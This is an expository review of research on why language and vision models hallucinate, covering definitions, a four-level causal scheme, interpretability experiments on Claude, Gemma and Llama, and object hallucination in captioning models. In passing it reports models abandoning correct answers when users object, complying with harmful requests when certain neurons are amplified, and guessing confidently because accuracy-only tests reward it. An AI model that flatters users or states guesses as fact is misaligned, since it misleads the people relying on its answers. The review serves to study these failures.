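# Causes of Hallucination in Language and Vision Models: Model, Observer, World and Input

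## What counts as a hallucination, and the four levels at which causes are sought

A hallucination is a false or unsupported output that a model presents as true or as grounded in the material it received. A chatbot's invented court case is a hallucination, and so is a caption that mentions a dog when the photograph has none. Many researchers also apply the term to generated images that do not follow part of the prompt. Researchers disagree about exactly what the term covers, and some object to the word itself.

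*A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2025) traces the word "hallucination" to psychology, where it means a percept-like experience without an external stimulus. Computer vision researchers adopted it around 2000 for super-resolution, the task of turning a coarse picture into a sharp one, in which a program is supposed to invent plausible detail. The word became a criticism when researchers applied it to systems meant to report what a picture or a document contains.

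One way to sort the causes of hallucination is by the level at which the error arises: the model, the observer (the people and tests that judge the model's outputs), the world (the limits of what anyone can learn about it), or the input. Telling these levels apart takes a little knowledge of how the models work.

### How the models produce their output

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of text. The pieces, or tokens, are words and fragments of words. Given the text so far, the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A program picks one, usually by a weighted random draw, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The probability of a whole answer $y_1,\dots,y_n$ to a prompt $x$ is therefore a product:

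$$p(y_1,\dots,y_n \mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{n} p(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

The formula has no term for truth. True answers often get a high probability because the network learned from human writing, which contains many true statements, but a false answer in the right style can score just as well. Each token also becomes part of the context for the next one. Once the model has generated the digits "193", the answer will be a year in the 1930s, whatever the right year was.

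The network gets its probabilities from training, which usually has several stages. In pretraining, a program shows the network text and adjusts its internal numbers, the weights, so that the token that really came next becomes more probable. *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) puts the amount of text at trillions of tokens. Developers collect it automatically from the web, which makes it hard to keep out fabricated or outdated material. Whatever the model learns about Portugal or basketball is spread across the weights rather than stored in a table of facts. Lecture notes from MIT describe the result, the base model, as a rudimentary chatbot that predicts the next word over and over. A base model can be unhelpful. It may well continue a question with four more questions, because exam papers list questions one after another.

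Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of examples of the behaviour the developers want, such as questions paired with good answers. The next stage is training on human ratings, or reinforcement learning from human feedback. Usually, people compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the developers adjust the model until its answers score well with that network. The MIT notes list reducing hallucinations among the goals of this stage, for instance by getting the model to express uncertainty. Many chatbots now also search the web or read documents before they answer, and the text they find becomes part of the prompt $x$.

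A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. According to *Survey of Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models*, it consists of a visual encoder, an adapter and a language model. The encoder typically divides the picture into small patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. The adapter converts those lists into the form in which the language model receives its tokens, and the language model then writes its answer one token at a time. In *What Makes LVLMs Hallucinate Less?*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) divide the design similarly, into linguistic foundation, visual representation and semantic alignment, and argue that hallucination stems fundamentally from this architecture. Whether or not that is true in general, a caption is still a string of probable next tokens, and the picture is one of several influences on the probabilities.

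Diffusion models, which generate images, work differently. In training, a program takes a real picture $x_0$ and mixes it with random noise $\varepsilon$:

$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon$$

The number $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step $t$ rises, so the picture gradually turns into static. The network receives the noisy picture, the step number and usually a caption, and learns to estimate the noise. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure static, uses the network to estimate the noise and removes some of it. It repeats this, often for dozens of steps, and the user's prompt influences each estimate. The result tends to resemble training pictures with similar captions. In the basic procedure, no step compares the finished picture with the prompt or the world.

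### Errors against a source and errors against the world

A judge can call an output wrong only by checking it against a reference. The field's two standard distinctions are both about that reference.

Researchers on automatic summarisation separated intrinsic from extrinsic hallucinations. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) describes an intrinsic hallucination as one that directly contradicts the source, and an extrinsic one as a statement that nobody can verify from the source. Zhang and colleagues give an example of each, though they do not use these labels. In the intrinsic example, a user asked a model to summarise a few lines about playing basketball with a friend named Hill, and the summary called the friend Lucas. In the extrinsic example, Zhang and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, several paragraphs about Steve Jobs and asked which temple in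 Japan Jobs's mentor had returned to. The model answered Eihei-ji, a detail the paragraphs did not contain. In summarisation research, an unsupported phrase like this counts as a hallucination whether or not it is true.

The same distinction applies to errors about pictures. If a vision-language model describes apples as peaches, one of Chen and colleagues' examples, the error is intrinsic because the description contradicts the image. A caption stating that the couple in a holiday snapshot are on their honeymoon would be extrinsic because nothing in the photograph supports the claim, though it may well be true.

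Factuality is agreement with the real world, and faithfulness is agreement with the material the model received. When a user asked for the mother of Afonso II of Portugal and a model named Queen Urraca of Castile instead of Dulce of Barcelona, the answer failed on factuality, since the user had supplied no document for it to contradict. The summary with Lucas in it failed on faithfulness. Chen and colleagues give image examples of both. A generator that draws a triangular clock when the prompt asks for an oval one is unfaithful to the prompt, and a vision-language model that mistakes the Louvre for the Egyptian pyramids makes a factual error.

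An output can be faithful to its source without being factually accurate, and vice versa. A faithful summary of a newspaper hoax repeats its false claims, while a summary that corrects them without saying so is accurate but unfaithful to the article.

In practice the labels are less firm than the definitions, because much depends on which reference the rater checks first. The photograph of the Louvre is part of the input, so one could say the answer about the pyramids contradicts the image. Chen and colleagues also classify as a factuality error a case in which an image generator produced an X-ray of the abdomen where they expected one of the chest, reasoning that the picture departs from medical knowledge. A rater comparing the picture with the prompt might just as reasonably call it unfaithful.

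Definitions also differ over claims that nobody can check. Zhang and colleagues count all unverifiable content as hallucination to keep the standard workable, but concede that others would exempt something like an idea for a research paper. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, use the word for confident, plausible falsehoods, so by their definition the answer about the temple would be a hallucination only if it were wrong. *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?* (2025), a survey of 64 studies from 2019 to 2024 in which people judged outputs for hallucination, found no consistent definition among them. Many of the studies also didn't report the judges' guidelines or how far the judges agreed with one another. Hallucination rates from different studies may therefore not measure the same thing.

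*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey covering text, image, video and audio, offers a single formal definition for all of them. An output $y$ of a model $f$ is hallucinatory if

$$p_v(y \mid x_{\text{input}}, x_{\text{external}}, f) < \epsilon$$

The symbol $v$ stands for a verifier that checks the output against the input, external knowledge, or both, and $\epsilon$ is a threshold. The formula is of little practical use for detecting hallucinations because it doesn't specify who the verifier is or who sets the threshold. But it does help identify four things an error may involve: the model, the verifier, knowledge about the world, and the input.

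### The four levels, and one wrong date

The four-level scheme turns that inventory into questions to ask about an error:

- Model level: did something in the network's stored knowledge, internal computation, architecture or training produce it?
- Observer level: did the people or automatic graders who judge outputs create it, either by what they label as an error or by what they reward?
- World level: was the fact too rare, too arbitrary or too recent for the model to have learned it, or is it unknowable altogether?
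- Input level: was the prompt or the supplied material ambiguous, incomplete, contradictory or built on a false premise?

The scheme most likely comes from Ho, Liang and Tao (2025), in *Review of Hallucination Understanding in Large Language and Vision Models*. They propose a "unified, multi-level framework" for hallucinations in text and images, to remedy what they see as a fragmented field. Their abstract does not name the levels. The questions in the list are based on a plain reading of the four labels, and Ho and colleagues may divide the levels differently.

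In an invented example, someone asks a chatbot without web access when the Tarnbeck bridge opened. The chatbot answers 1931, but the local council's records give 1934.

At the model level, an investigator would look for causes inside the network. Suppose the pretraining text included one council page that gave the date. A single page may affect the weights only slightly, so that the network gives 1931 a probability of 9% and 1934 a probability of 8%, spreads the rest over other years, and the random draw lands on 1931. Or perhaps the weights hold the date well enough, but this wording of the question fails to bring it out. The investigator can test for that by rewording the question and checking whether the network answers 1934. Fine-tuning could also be a cause. If nearly every example question came with a confident answer, the network learned to give a year whenever a question called for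 one, even if its weights didn't hold the date.

At the world level, the problem is that the date can barely be inferred from other facts. Someone who knew the river, the county and the style of the railings might guess the decade but could hardly do better. If no page in the training text gave the year, no network could have learned it, however large or well designed, and the best available answer was to admit ignorance. The weights also cannot contain a change made after training ended, such as the new date of a bridge that closed and reopened last month. This explains why the knowledge is missing, but not why the chatbot gave a year anyway. That explanation has to come from the network or from the people who trained and tested it.

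Those people come in at the observer level, in two ways. They may have created the error by labelling it. Suppose walkers began to use the bridge in 1931 and the mayor cut the ribbon in 1934. Then the chatbot's date and the council's date rest on different meanings of "opened", and whoever marked the answer wrong chose the council's meaning. Or they may have encouraged the error beforehand by rewarding guesses. Kalai and colleagues argue that tests which score only accuracy do this inadvertently. Zhang and colleagues show a similar attitude when they list "under-informativeness" among problems other than hallucination. Their example is a model that replies that it does not know and suggests a search engine, which would have been the right reply about the Tarnbeck bridge.

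At the input level, researchers look for the cause in the question. Tarnbeck may have two bridges, a road bridge from 1931 and a footbridge from 1934, and the user did not specify which. Li, Li and colleagues, in *Ambiguity processing in Large Language Models*, treat unresolved ambiguity as a primary pathway to hallucination. The ambiguity may lie in the language, in the background knowledge a question assumes, in the speaker's intent, or between a text and an image. The prompt may also have supplied the wrong year, if the user asked why the bridge opened as early as 1931.

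More than one of these diagnoses can be correct at once. A model may store a rare fact only weakly in its weights and tend to guess when asked about it, and an ambiguous question makes the problem worse. A successful repair also does not show which diagnosis was right. A web search that found the council page would correct the answer whether the network had stored the date poorly or the date had never appeared in its training data.

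### What the output is judged against, and what produced it

The word "level" can refer to how a hallucination is characterised or to where its cause is sought. Ho and colleagues use it in the first sense. In their abstract, they use a multi-level framework to characterise hallucinations, then link them to specific mechanisms in a model's lifecycle, from data collection through training to use. In a later wording of the abstract, they again characterise hallucinations before tracing their "root causes". They find that hallucinations often stem from predictable patterns in the data and from inherited biases.

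A level might name the standard by which someone judges an output. On that reading, an input-level hallucination conflicts with the prompt or the document, a world-level one with the facts, an observer-level one with a person's judgement or expectations, and a model-level one with the model's own output elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues sort text hallucinations in nearly this way, into those that conflict with the input, with established facts, and with what the model itself wrote earlier. Their example of self-contradiction is a short text in which the commissioner of the National Basketball Association is first Adam Silver and later Stern, Silver's predecessor. A reader can see this contradiction without knowing how the network works.

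Alternatively, a level might name what produced the error, as in the four questions above. These readings often classify the same error differently. Suppose the user pastes the council page, which gives the date as 1934, into the prompt, and the chatbot still answers 1931. If the level names the standard that the answer fails to meet, this is an input-level error, because the answer contradicts the page. If it names the cause, this is probably a model-level error, because nothing was wrong with the input and the network failed to use it.

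The confusion is greatest at the observer level, where one label covers two roles. *From Hallucination to Reliability* (2025), a philosophical account of generative models in science, argues that what counts as an error depends partly on how a scientific community interprets outputs of that kind. Such a convention determines which outputs are mistakes but doesn't cause the model to produce them. The raters whose preferences are used in training are also observers, and their preferences do change what the model produces.

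The meanings of older terms have shifted in the same way. "Intrinsic" and "extrinsic" describe how an output relates to its source, but *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* reports a definition in which the same words distinguish model-driven causes from knowledge-driven ones. Surveys that cover only causes usually organize them by lifecycle stage, as Alansari and Luqman (2025) do in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, starting with data collection. These stages do not correspond to the four levels. For example, *Survey of Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models* traces errors to training data, training tasks, visual encoding and text generation, most of which would fall under the model in the four-level scheme.

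The order of the two steps supports reading the levels as standards to check an answer against, because if the framework already named the causes, the second step would have little to add. But the labels make this reading less natural. "Model level", in particular, sounds more like a place where something went wrong than a standard.

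## Model level: false facts about a half-recognised name

The most detailed account of a hallucination arising inside a language model concerns questions about people. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, traced what happens in Claude 3.5 Haiku between a question about a named person and the first word of the answer. They found that the model declines to answer by default. A familiar name switches this default off, and this can happen even when the model has little other information about the person, so that its answer is a guess.

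A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers, the hidden state, and revises the list at each layer of the network. The individual numbers are often hard to interpret, so the researchers trained a second network to imitate the model's computation with a much larger set of units, called features. Only a few features are active at any moment, and many respond to something recognisable, such as Texas or the symptoms of a particular illness. For each prompt, the researchers graphed which features strengthened or weakened which others. They checked parts of the graph by turning features up or down and seeing whether the answer changed.

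### An unknown name, a famous one and one in between

The unknown name was Michael Batkin. When the researchers ran Haiku as a base model, with no chat format around the text, it continued the sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". That is reasonable for a text predictor, since a sentence that begins this way nearly always ends with a sport. When they put the same question to the model as a user, something added by fine-tuning blocked the guess, and the model apologised and wrote that it could find no definitive record of such a sports figure.

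In the graph for the chat version, the block came from a group of features that the researchers labelled "can't answer", which push the first word towards an apology. Features that respond to the chat format activate this group whatever the question is about, and a group of features for unfamiliar names strengthened it further. The tokens of the name and a general feature for first names were enough to activate the unfamiliar-name features, which suggests that any name counts as unfamiliar until other features suppress the signal. The word "sport" activated features that favour naming a sport, but the push towards an apology was stronger.

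Michael Jordan's name activated features specific to Jordan, which activated others for "known entity" and "known answer". The "known" features inhibited the "can't answer" features, which stayed weak or inactive. The Jordan features and the general push towards naming a sport supported the model's answer, "Basketball".

Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, was an intermediate case. When asked for a paper by Karpathy, Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he did not write. It declined when asked for one by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher. In the Karpathy graph, several of the "known" features from the Jordan prompt were active, though more weakly, and inhibited the "can't answer" group. The name was familiar enough to prevent a refusal, but Haiku did not produce a correct title. Once the answer had begun "One notable paper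 by Andrej Karpathy is", a famous title from the same field was a very probable continuation.

The researchers then changed the features directly:

| Question | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Batkin's sport | "Known answer" features up | The model names a seemingly random sport, in one case chess |
| Jordan's sport | "Known answer" features down | It sometimes answers with words such as "Hypothetical" |
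| Jordan's sport | "Unknown name" features up | It still does not decline |
| A paper by Batson | "Known answer" features up | It hallucinates, more strongly as the features rise |
| A paper by Karpathy | "Known answer" features down | It eventually declines |

This is causal evidence because the researchers could produce a hallucination about Batkin and remove the one about Karpathy by changing the same kind of feature. But it is incomplete, since the failed attempt to make the model decline to answer about Jordan did not fit the graph, and most interventions had interesting effects only when they were far stronger than the features' natural activity. The researchers concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism. They also chose to present cases in which their method had worked, and Karpathy is a single example. The graph also does not show whether Haiku had stored a real Karpathy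 title.

### Earlier evidence from Gemma and Llama

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) had found part of this mechanism four months earlier in smaller models. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, they studied Google's Gemma 2 in versions with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and repeated the work on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database, and had the models fill in facts about each. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They discarded the entities in between, which were the cases most like Karpathy's.

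Their tool was the sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. For each feature $j$ they computed the share $f_j$ of known and of unknown entities on which it was active, and took the difference:

$$s_j^{\text{unknown}} = f_j^{\text{unknown}} - f_j^{\text{known}}$$

A score of 1 would mean the feature was active on every unknown entity and on no known one. They scored features for known entities the other way round. To avoid features that worked only for, say, obscure films, they chose the feature with the highest minimum score across the four types of entity. The best features were in the middle layers. In the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma, the top "unknown" feature responded to an invented player called Wilson Brown, and also to altered versions of real names, such as "Michael Joordan" and a Beatles song called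 "Turquoise Submarine".

Ferrando and colleagues tested whether the features did anything by steering, which means adding a multiple of a feature's direction $d_j$ to the hidden state $x$:

$$x^{\text{new}} = x + \alpha d_j$$

On 100 questions about unknown entities, steering with the "unknown" feature made the smaller Gemma chat model decline to answer almost every time. Steering with the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly, although it got the model to invent a fact about Wilson Brown. Removing the "unknown" direction from the weights reduced refusals much more. As in the Claude experiments, the steering was strong, and the added vector was about twice as long as the hidden state.

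The autoencoders were trained on the base model, yet their features controlled refusals in the chat model. Ferrando and colleagues infer that pretraining had already produced a familiarity signal and that fine-tuning repurposed it. That would explain the pickleball answer, since a base model may well have the signal without having been trained to refuse based on it.

The features also affected how the model retrieved facts. When a prompt names a known entity, certain attention heads, the components that move information between token positions, copy facts from the last token of the name to the end of the prompt, where the answer begins. These heads attended less to unknown names, and steering with the "unknown" feature reduced their attention even to known ones. So the feature seems to influence both whether the model declines to answer and how well it retrieves the fact. Despite this signal,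 when the researchers asked the smaller Gemma whether it was sure it knew an entity, it leaned towards "Yes" even for unknown ones.

### Neurons that predict a false answer

Other researchers have started from the errors and looked for what accompanies them inside the network. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied single neurons, the units in a network's feedforward layers. They had each model answer trivia questions ten times each, and kept 1,000 questions that it always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong without ever declining. For each neuron, they measured its share of its layer's output while the model generated the words of the answer. They then trained a classifier on these measurements to tell false answers from true ones, with a penalty that pushed most neurons' weights to zero. They called the neurons that the classifier associated with false answers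 H-Neurons.

Fewer than 0.1% of neurons survived the penalty, and they predicted errors well. Gao and colleagues compared them with equally large sets of random neurons on new trivia questions and on questions about things that do not exist, such as an invented medicine:

| Model | Neurons used, per 100,000 | Accuracy on trivia (random neurons) | Accuracy on invented entities (random neurons) |
|---|---|---|---|
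| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 35 | 78.4% (61.7%) | 91.1% (80.9%) |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 1 | 81.0% (61.1%) | 86.6% (57.4%) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 10 | 76.9% (62.0%) | 71.9% (56.9%) |
| Gemma-3-27B | 18 | 83.6% (65.2%) | 95.9% (58.2%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 70.1% (56.1%) | 43.1% (50.6%) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1 | 82.7% (68.4%) | 96.7% (69.6%) |

The exception is Llama-3.1-8B, where the selected neurons did worse than randomly chosen ones on invented entities. Gao and colleagues overlook this result when they describe the neurons as robust across all their scenarios.

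To test whether the neurons were causes and not only predictors, Gao and colleagues also multiplied the neurons' activity by factors between 0 and 3. The more they amplified it, the more the models tended to accept false premises, follow misleading text, abandon correct answers when a user objected and comply with harmful requests. The rise was uneven, with dips in some models. Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons carry a general tendency to comply, and that inventing an answer is one instance of it. The interventions support a causal link to compliance, but they are weaker evidence of a link to false facts, because none of the four tests used plain factual questions.

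The same classifiers worked on the base models, and fine-tuning had changed these neurons' weights less than those of most other neurons. The neurons therefore probably formed during pretraining, like Ferrando and colleagues' familiarity features.

A re-test gives reason for caution. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) applied a slightly stricter version of the method to Gemma 3 4B and to MedGemma 4B, a related medical model. The neurons again predicted errors. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random false answer above a random true one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). For Gemma, it was 0.81 on trivia, 0.97 on biomedical questions and 0.63 on questions people had typed into a search engine.

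The causal effects were small and went in an unexpected direction. Switching off the neurons lowered Gemma's accuracy on trivia from 49.6% to 47.2%, while switching off random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2%. MedGemma's accuracy on biomedical questions fell from 48.6% to 47.7%. If the neurons caused false answers, one would expect accuracy to hold steady or rise without them. Cavus and colleagues read the drop as support for causal control because it was statistically significant and random neurons did not reproduce it. But their judge marked explicit refusals as incorrect, so a model that declined more often would have lost accuracy even if it made fewer false statements. They also did not check whether the intervention had damaged the model's general abilities, which they name as the most important follow-up.

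They also doubt that the selected neurons are special. Of the 22 neurons their procedure selected in Gemma across the three sets of questions, 19 were strongly correlated with neurons it did not select. When neurons are correlated, the penalty keeps one of the group more or less arbitrarily. No neuron was selected for all three sets. Something in these networks varies with false answers, but the few neurons selected are probably a sample from a larger pattern.

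Studies of other internal signals are mostly correlational. *HalluSAE* (2026) reports individual sparse-autoencoder features that correlate with particular errors, two with wrong numbers and two with swapped entities. In *What are Models Thinking about?*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared true and hallucinated outputs on a set of factual questions and a set of news summaries. In both sets, attention was more spread out when the output was hallucinated, while average hidden activations barely differed. The share of attention going to earlier text distinguished true from hallucinated outputs only in the summaries. Scattered attention might cause errors, or it might result from having no relevant fact to attend to. Ferrando and colleagues' steering results suggest that, for names at least, a signal of unfamiliarity comes first and reduces the attention.

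### Lacking a fact and failing to produce it

As with the date of the Tarnbeck bridge, a network may lack a fact, or hold it but fail to produce it. Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, devised a way to distinguish these cases using a model's answers. They asked the model each question six times after three solved examples, once taking the most probable token at every step and five times with some randomness. They classed the question as one of ignorance if the right answer never appeared, and took the model to hold the fact if it appeared all six times. They excluded questions that the model answered correctly only some of the time.

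They then repeated the questions the model could answer, using four different prompts. The first told the model to be factual and precise, and the second put the request in the voice of an invented persona. The third told a story, with typing errors, about a weak student who needed only half marks. The fourth, which they call snowballing, placed three wrongly answered questions before the real one. They counted a wrong answer to any of these prompts as an error despite knowledge. For instance, Llama 3.1 8B had given the polar bear as the national animal of Greenland, but it gave the Arctic fox when told to be factual.

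When the prompt asked for factual answers, three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters made such errors on 4% to 12% of the questions they could answer, across two sets of questions. Under snowballing, where the prompt contains false answers, the range was 11% to 24%. The lower figures are better evidence for a cause inside the model, because under snowballing the input also partly causes the errors.

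Only errors despite knowledge can be purely model-level, because the network had stored the fact in training but failed to use it correctly. Errors caused by ignorance may originate at the world level, though the network still contributes when it answers instead of declining, as Haiku did about Batkin after the researchers amplified its "known answer" features.

When Simhi and colleagues added an instruction to answer factually despite any problems in the text, it corrected between 9% and 51% of the errors despite knowledge, depending on model and prompt, but at most 3.2% of the errors from ignorance. This follows partly from the definitions, since a fact counts as known only if some wording gets the model to state it. A simple classifier could also partly distinguish the two kinds of error from the network's hidden states. It sorted answers into correct, ignorant and wrong despite knowledge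 with about 50% accuracy for the milder prompts and 60% to 70% for snowballing, compared with 33% by chance.

*Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) reports that models can give a wrong answer with high certainty even when they hold the right one. *HACK* (2025) calls this certainty misalignment and sets three conditions for it: the model holds the right answer, gives a wrong one to a natural prompt, and does so with certainty above a set threshold. Any safeguard that relies on the model's confidence would miss these errors.

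Later work suggests that failure to produce a stored fact is common in much stronger models. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To find out whether a model had stored a fact $f$, they gave it the original passage up to the point where the fact appears and had it complete the sentence or answer a question. To find out whether it knew the fact, they asked four questions without the passage, two of them in reverse. If the fact is that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, the reverse question is which band played its first gig there. With $g(q)$ as the share of gradable answers to question $q$ that were correct, their definitions are

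$$\text{stored: } \exists q \in E_f,\; g(q) > 0.5 \qquad\qquad \text{known: } \forall q \in Q_f,\; g(q) > 0.5$$

where $E_f$ contains the two tasks with the passage and $Q_f$ the four questions without it.

By this measure GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but they failed to recall about a quarter to a third of all the facts when they had to answer immediately. Recall was worst for rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro had stored nearly as large a share of the facts from the least-visited pages (94.5%) as from the most-visited (99.5%), but it could directly recall only 63.3% of the stored rare facts, compared with 84.6% of the stored popular ones. When models built for step-by-step reasoning could work through the question before answering, they recovered 40% to 65% of the stored facts they had missed, and far fewer of those they had not stored.

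The definitions account for some of this gap. A fact counts as "stored" after one success, but as "known" only after four, including the reverse questions. Developers are also likely to favour Wikipedia in training, so the storage rate could be much lower for facts found only on obscure web pages. Still, the results complicate Simhi and colleagues' test. After six attempts at one form of a question, the test may count a fact as unknown when the model would have recalled it with a longer passage or more time to reason. Errors that look like gaps in the training data may therefore be model-level failures.

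### How far the findings carry over to other models

Unlike Claude, at least one model answers by default. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, put 784 questions to three small models. Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B declined 147 times, always on questions about events after its training data ended, nearly all of which mention a year. It never declined questions about obscure older facts, such as who won Best Actor at the 1968 Academy Awards, though it got about two-thirds of those wrong. Kazei searched 32,768 features and found some that marked refusals but none that marked false answers in general. Kazei concludes that this model answers by default and that its hallucinations are ordinary attempts to answer when the fact is missing. The explanation for Claude's hallucinations does not apply here, because this model has no default refusal that a familiar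 name could switch off.

Kazei groups Llama 3.2 3B with Claude and Gemma because it declined 97.5% of the questions about recent events that it failed to answer correctly. That is weaker evidence than a trace of the features, since a model could decline often for other reasons. The difference may come from fine-tuning. Meta's report on Llama 3 describes a stage that trains the model to decline questions it would otherwise answer confidently and wrongly, and Kazei found nothing comparable in the reports on Qwen3 and Gemma. But according to the Gemma 2 report, quoted by Ferrando and colleagues, that model's training data included some examples that encourage refusals, so the models may differ only in degree. Training and tests that reward guessing could presumably shift the default towards answering.

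Kazei also shows that an intervention can look much stronger or weaker depending on what one counts. Pushing Qwen's hidden state towards refusal made 97% of previously wrong answers open with a typical refusal phrase such as "As of my knowledge cutoff", but only 30% ended as refusals. In most of the other cases, the model started to decline and then answered anyway. Forcing the opening words without changing the hidden state had about the same effect. The test used only 30 questions.

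Predictions of error from internal states need a similar check, because a classifier may only be detecting that a question is hard or mentions a recent year. Kazei compared classifiers that read the hidden state with others that used only features of the question. On a separate set of questions about entities of varying popularity, the hidden-state classifiers were 24.9 percentage points better at predicting whether Llama would answer correctly, but only 4.4 points better for Qwen. The gain was just 5.8 points for a version of Qwen with more than twice as many parameters, so size does not explain the difference between Llama and Qwen. Gao and colleagues compared the neurons they had identified with random neurons, which is a weaker test.

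Models make different errors even where their knowledge overlaps. Simhi and colleagues tested two models on trivia questions that both could answer, and found that changed prompts caused them to get largely different questions wrong. Interventions also tended to have weaker effects on larger models. Ferrando and colleagues' steering worked less well on the larger Gemma than on the smaller one, and amplifying H-Neurons raised compliance more slowly in the three larger models than in the three smaller ones. Apart from Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose size Anthropic has not published, the largest model in any of these interventions had 70 billion parameters. Calderon and colleagues could study GPT-5 and Gemini 3 only through their answers, because their developers do not release the weights.

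## Model level: objects that are not in the picture and hands with extra fingers

When a vision-language model describes a fork that is not in the photograph, researchers call the error object hallucination. A gap in the model's stored facts cannot explain the mistake, because the photograph was part of the input. When a chatbot names the wrong paper, by contrast, it can be hard to tell whether the network ever stored the right one. Image generators that draw six-fingered hands also seem to err for internal reasons, since small ones do it without any prompt, even when every hand in their training pictures has five fingers.

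### From the picture to the word

LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023, is a common test subject. Its visual encoder is CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. It divides a picture 336 pixels square into 576 patches. The probability of each next token $y_t$ then depends on the picture $v$ as well as on the question $x$ and the words so far:

$$p(y_t \mid v, x, y_{<t})$$

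The formula doesn't fix how much the picture counts. The language model had learned from text that forks go with knives before anyone connected it to an encoder, and captioned photographs reinforce the association. Suppose, as a simplification, that words and picture contribute separately to the log-odds of "fork" after "a plate, a knife and a". If the words contribute +3 and an unclear stretch of tablecloth contributes −1, the total is +2, so "fork" still has a probability of 88% even though the picture counts against it.

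The POPE benchmark tests for such habits with yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a photograph. The absent objects are chosen at random in one version, while the adversarial version uses objects that often appear alongside those in the photograph. LLaVA-1.5 answered 87.1% of the random version correctly and 83.6% of the adversarial version. For Qwen-VL, an early vision-language model from Alibaba, accuracy fell from 87.4% to 82.5%. The drop fits the idea that familiar combinations mislead the models, but most of their errors remain when the absent objects are random.

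Visual contrastive decoding, a well-known fix, tries to subtract the habit. The program runs the model on the real picture $v$ and on a distorted copy $v'$. Whatever the model still predicts from the distorted copy presumably owes little to the picture, so the program favours words whose score (logit) is higher with the real one:

$$\text{logit}_{\text{new}}(y)=\text{logit}(y\mid v,x)+\alpha\,[\text{logit}(y\mid v,x)-\text{logit}(y\mid v',x)]$$

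### Missing a spoon and inventing a sink

Si, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Two Causes, Not One*, object that such fixes treat two different errors as one. In an omission, the model misses an object that is there. In a fabrication, it asserts one that is not. (A caption that merely leaves out a spoon states nothing false, so by the definition used so far an omission is a hallucination only if the model denies the object.)

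In Si and colleagues' example of an omission, a model was shown a photograph of a person holding a spoon and answered "no" when asked whether there was a spoon. Attention heads that reliably locate objects mentioned in the text had concentrated on the patches showing the spoon, so Si and colleagues conclude that the encoder had captured it and the language model gave the evidence too little weight. In their example of a fabrication, the picture showed a toilet, and the model also reported a sink, apparently based on part of the toilet. They attribute this to training pictures in which toilets and sinks appear together.

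These are single cases, and attention shows only which patches the network used. The numbers for the spoon's patches might have fitted a pen equally well.

Their intervention covers more ground. When Si and colleagues increased attention to the patches that already received the most, the model answered "yes" more often. When they increased attention to the neglected patches, it answered "no" more often. Both effects appeared whether or not the object was in the picture. A fix that works like the first intervention would therefore correct some omissions and add fabrications, which is what they found for visual contrastive decoding:

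| Accuracy on POPE | Random | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 87.1% | 83.6% |
| with contrastive decoding | 88.4% | 79.3% |
| with Si and colleagues' method | 89.8% | 85.8% |
| Qwen-VL | 87.4% | 82.5% |
| with contrastive decoding | 88.8% | 79.8% |
| with Si and colleagues' method | 89.7% | 84.5% |

They also argue that a related fix, which contrasts the full picture with its least important patches, is mathematically equivalent to boosting the strongest patches. The equivalence holds only if the scores for the full picture are a fixed weighted average of the scores for the strong and weak patches. A network may not meet this condition, so the argument is better read as an analogy.

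The trade-off alone would not show that there are two causes, because adjusting a single threshold can also reduce misses while increasing false alarms. Si and colleagues' method is better evidence, because it improved accuracy on both kinds of question. It relies on the strongest patches lying close together when the object is present and being scattered when it is absent. The method finds the centre of those patches and slightly boosts attention in a square around it. If the object is present, the square tends to cover it, and the boost favours "yes". If the object is absent, the square includes many patches that had received little attention, and the boost favours "no". The method then amplifies the resulting change in the hidden states. When Si and colleagues instead boosted the strongest patches wherever they lay, LLaVA's accuracy on the adversarial questions fell below that of the unaltered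 model.

So the network's attention contains information about whether the object is present that its answers do not fully use. Wang and colleagues found that attention was more scattered when a text model hallucinated, which is consistent with this. These findings do not yet prove that omissions and fabrications have separate origins. *COPO* (2025) proposes a similar division, in which omissions occur when the model fails to capture relevant features and fabrications occur when irrelevant features, such as the background, influence the answer.

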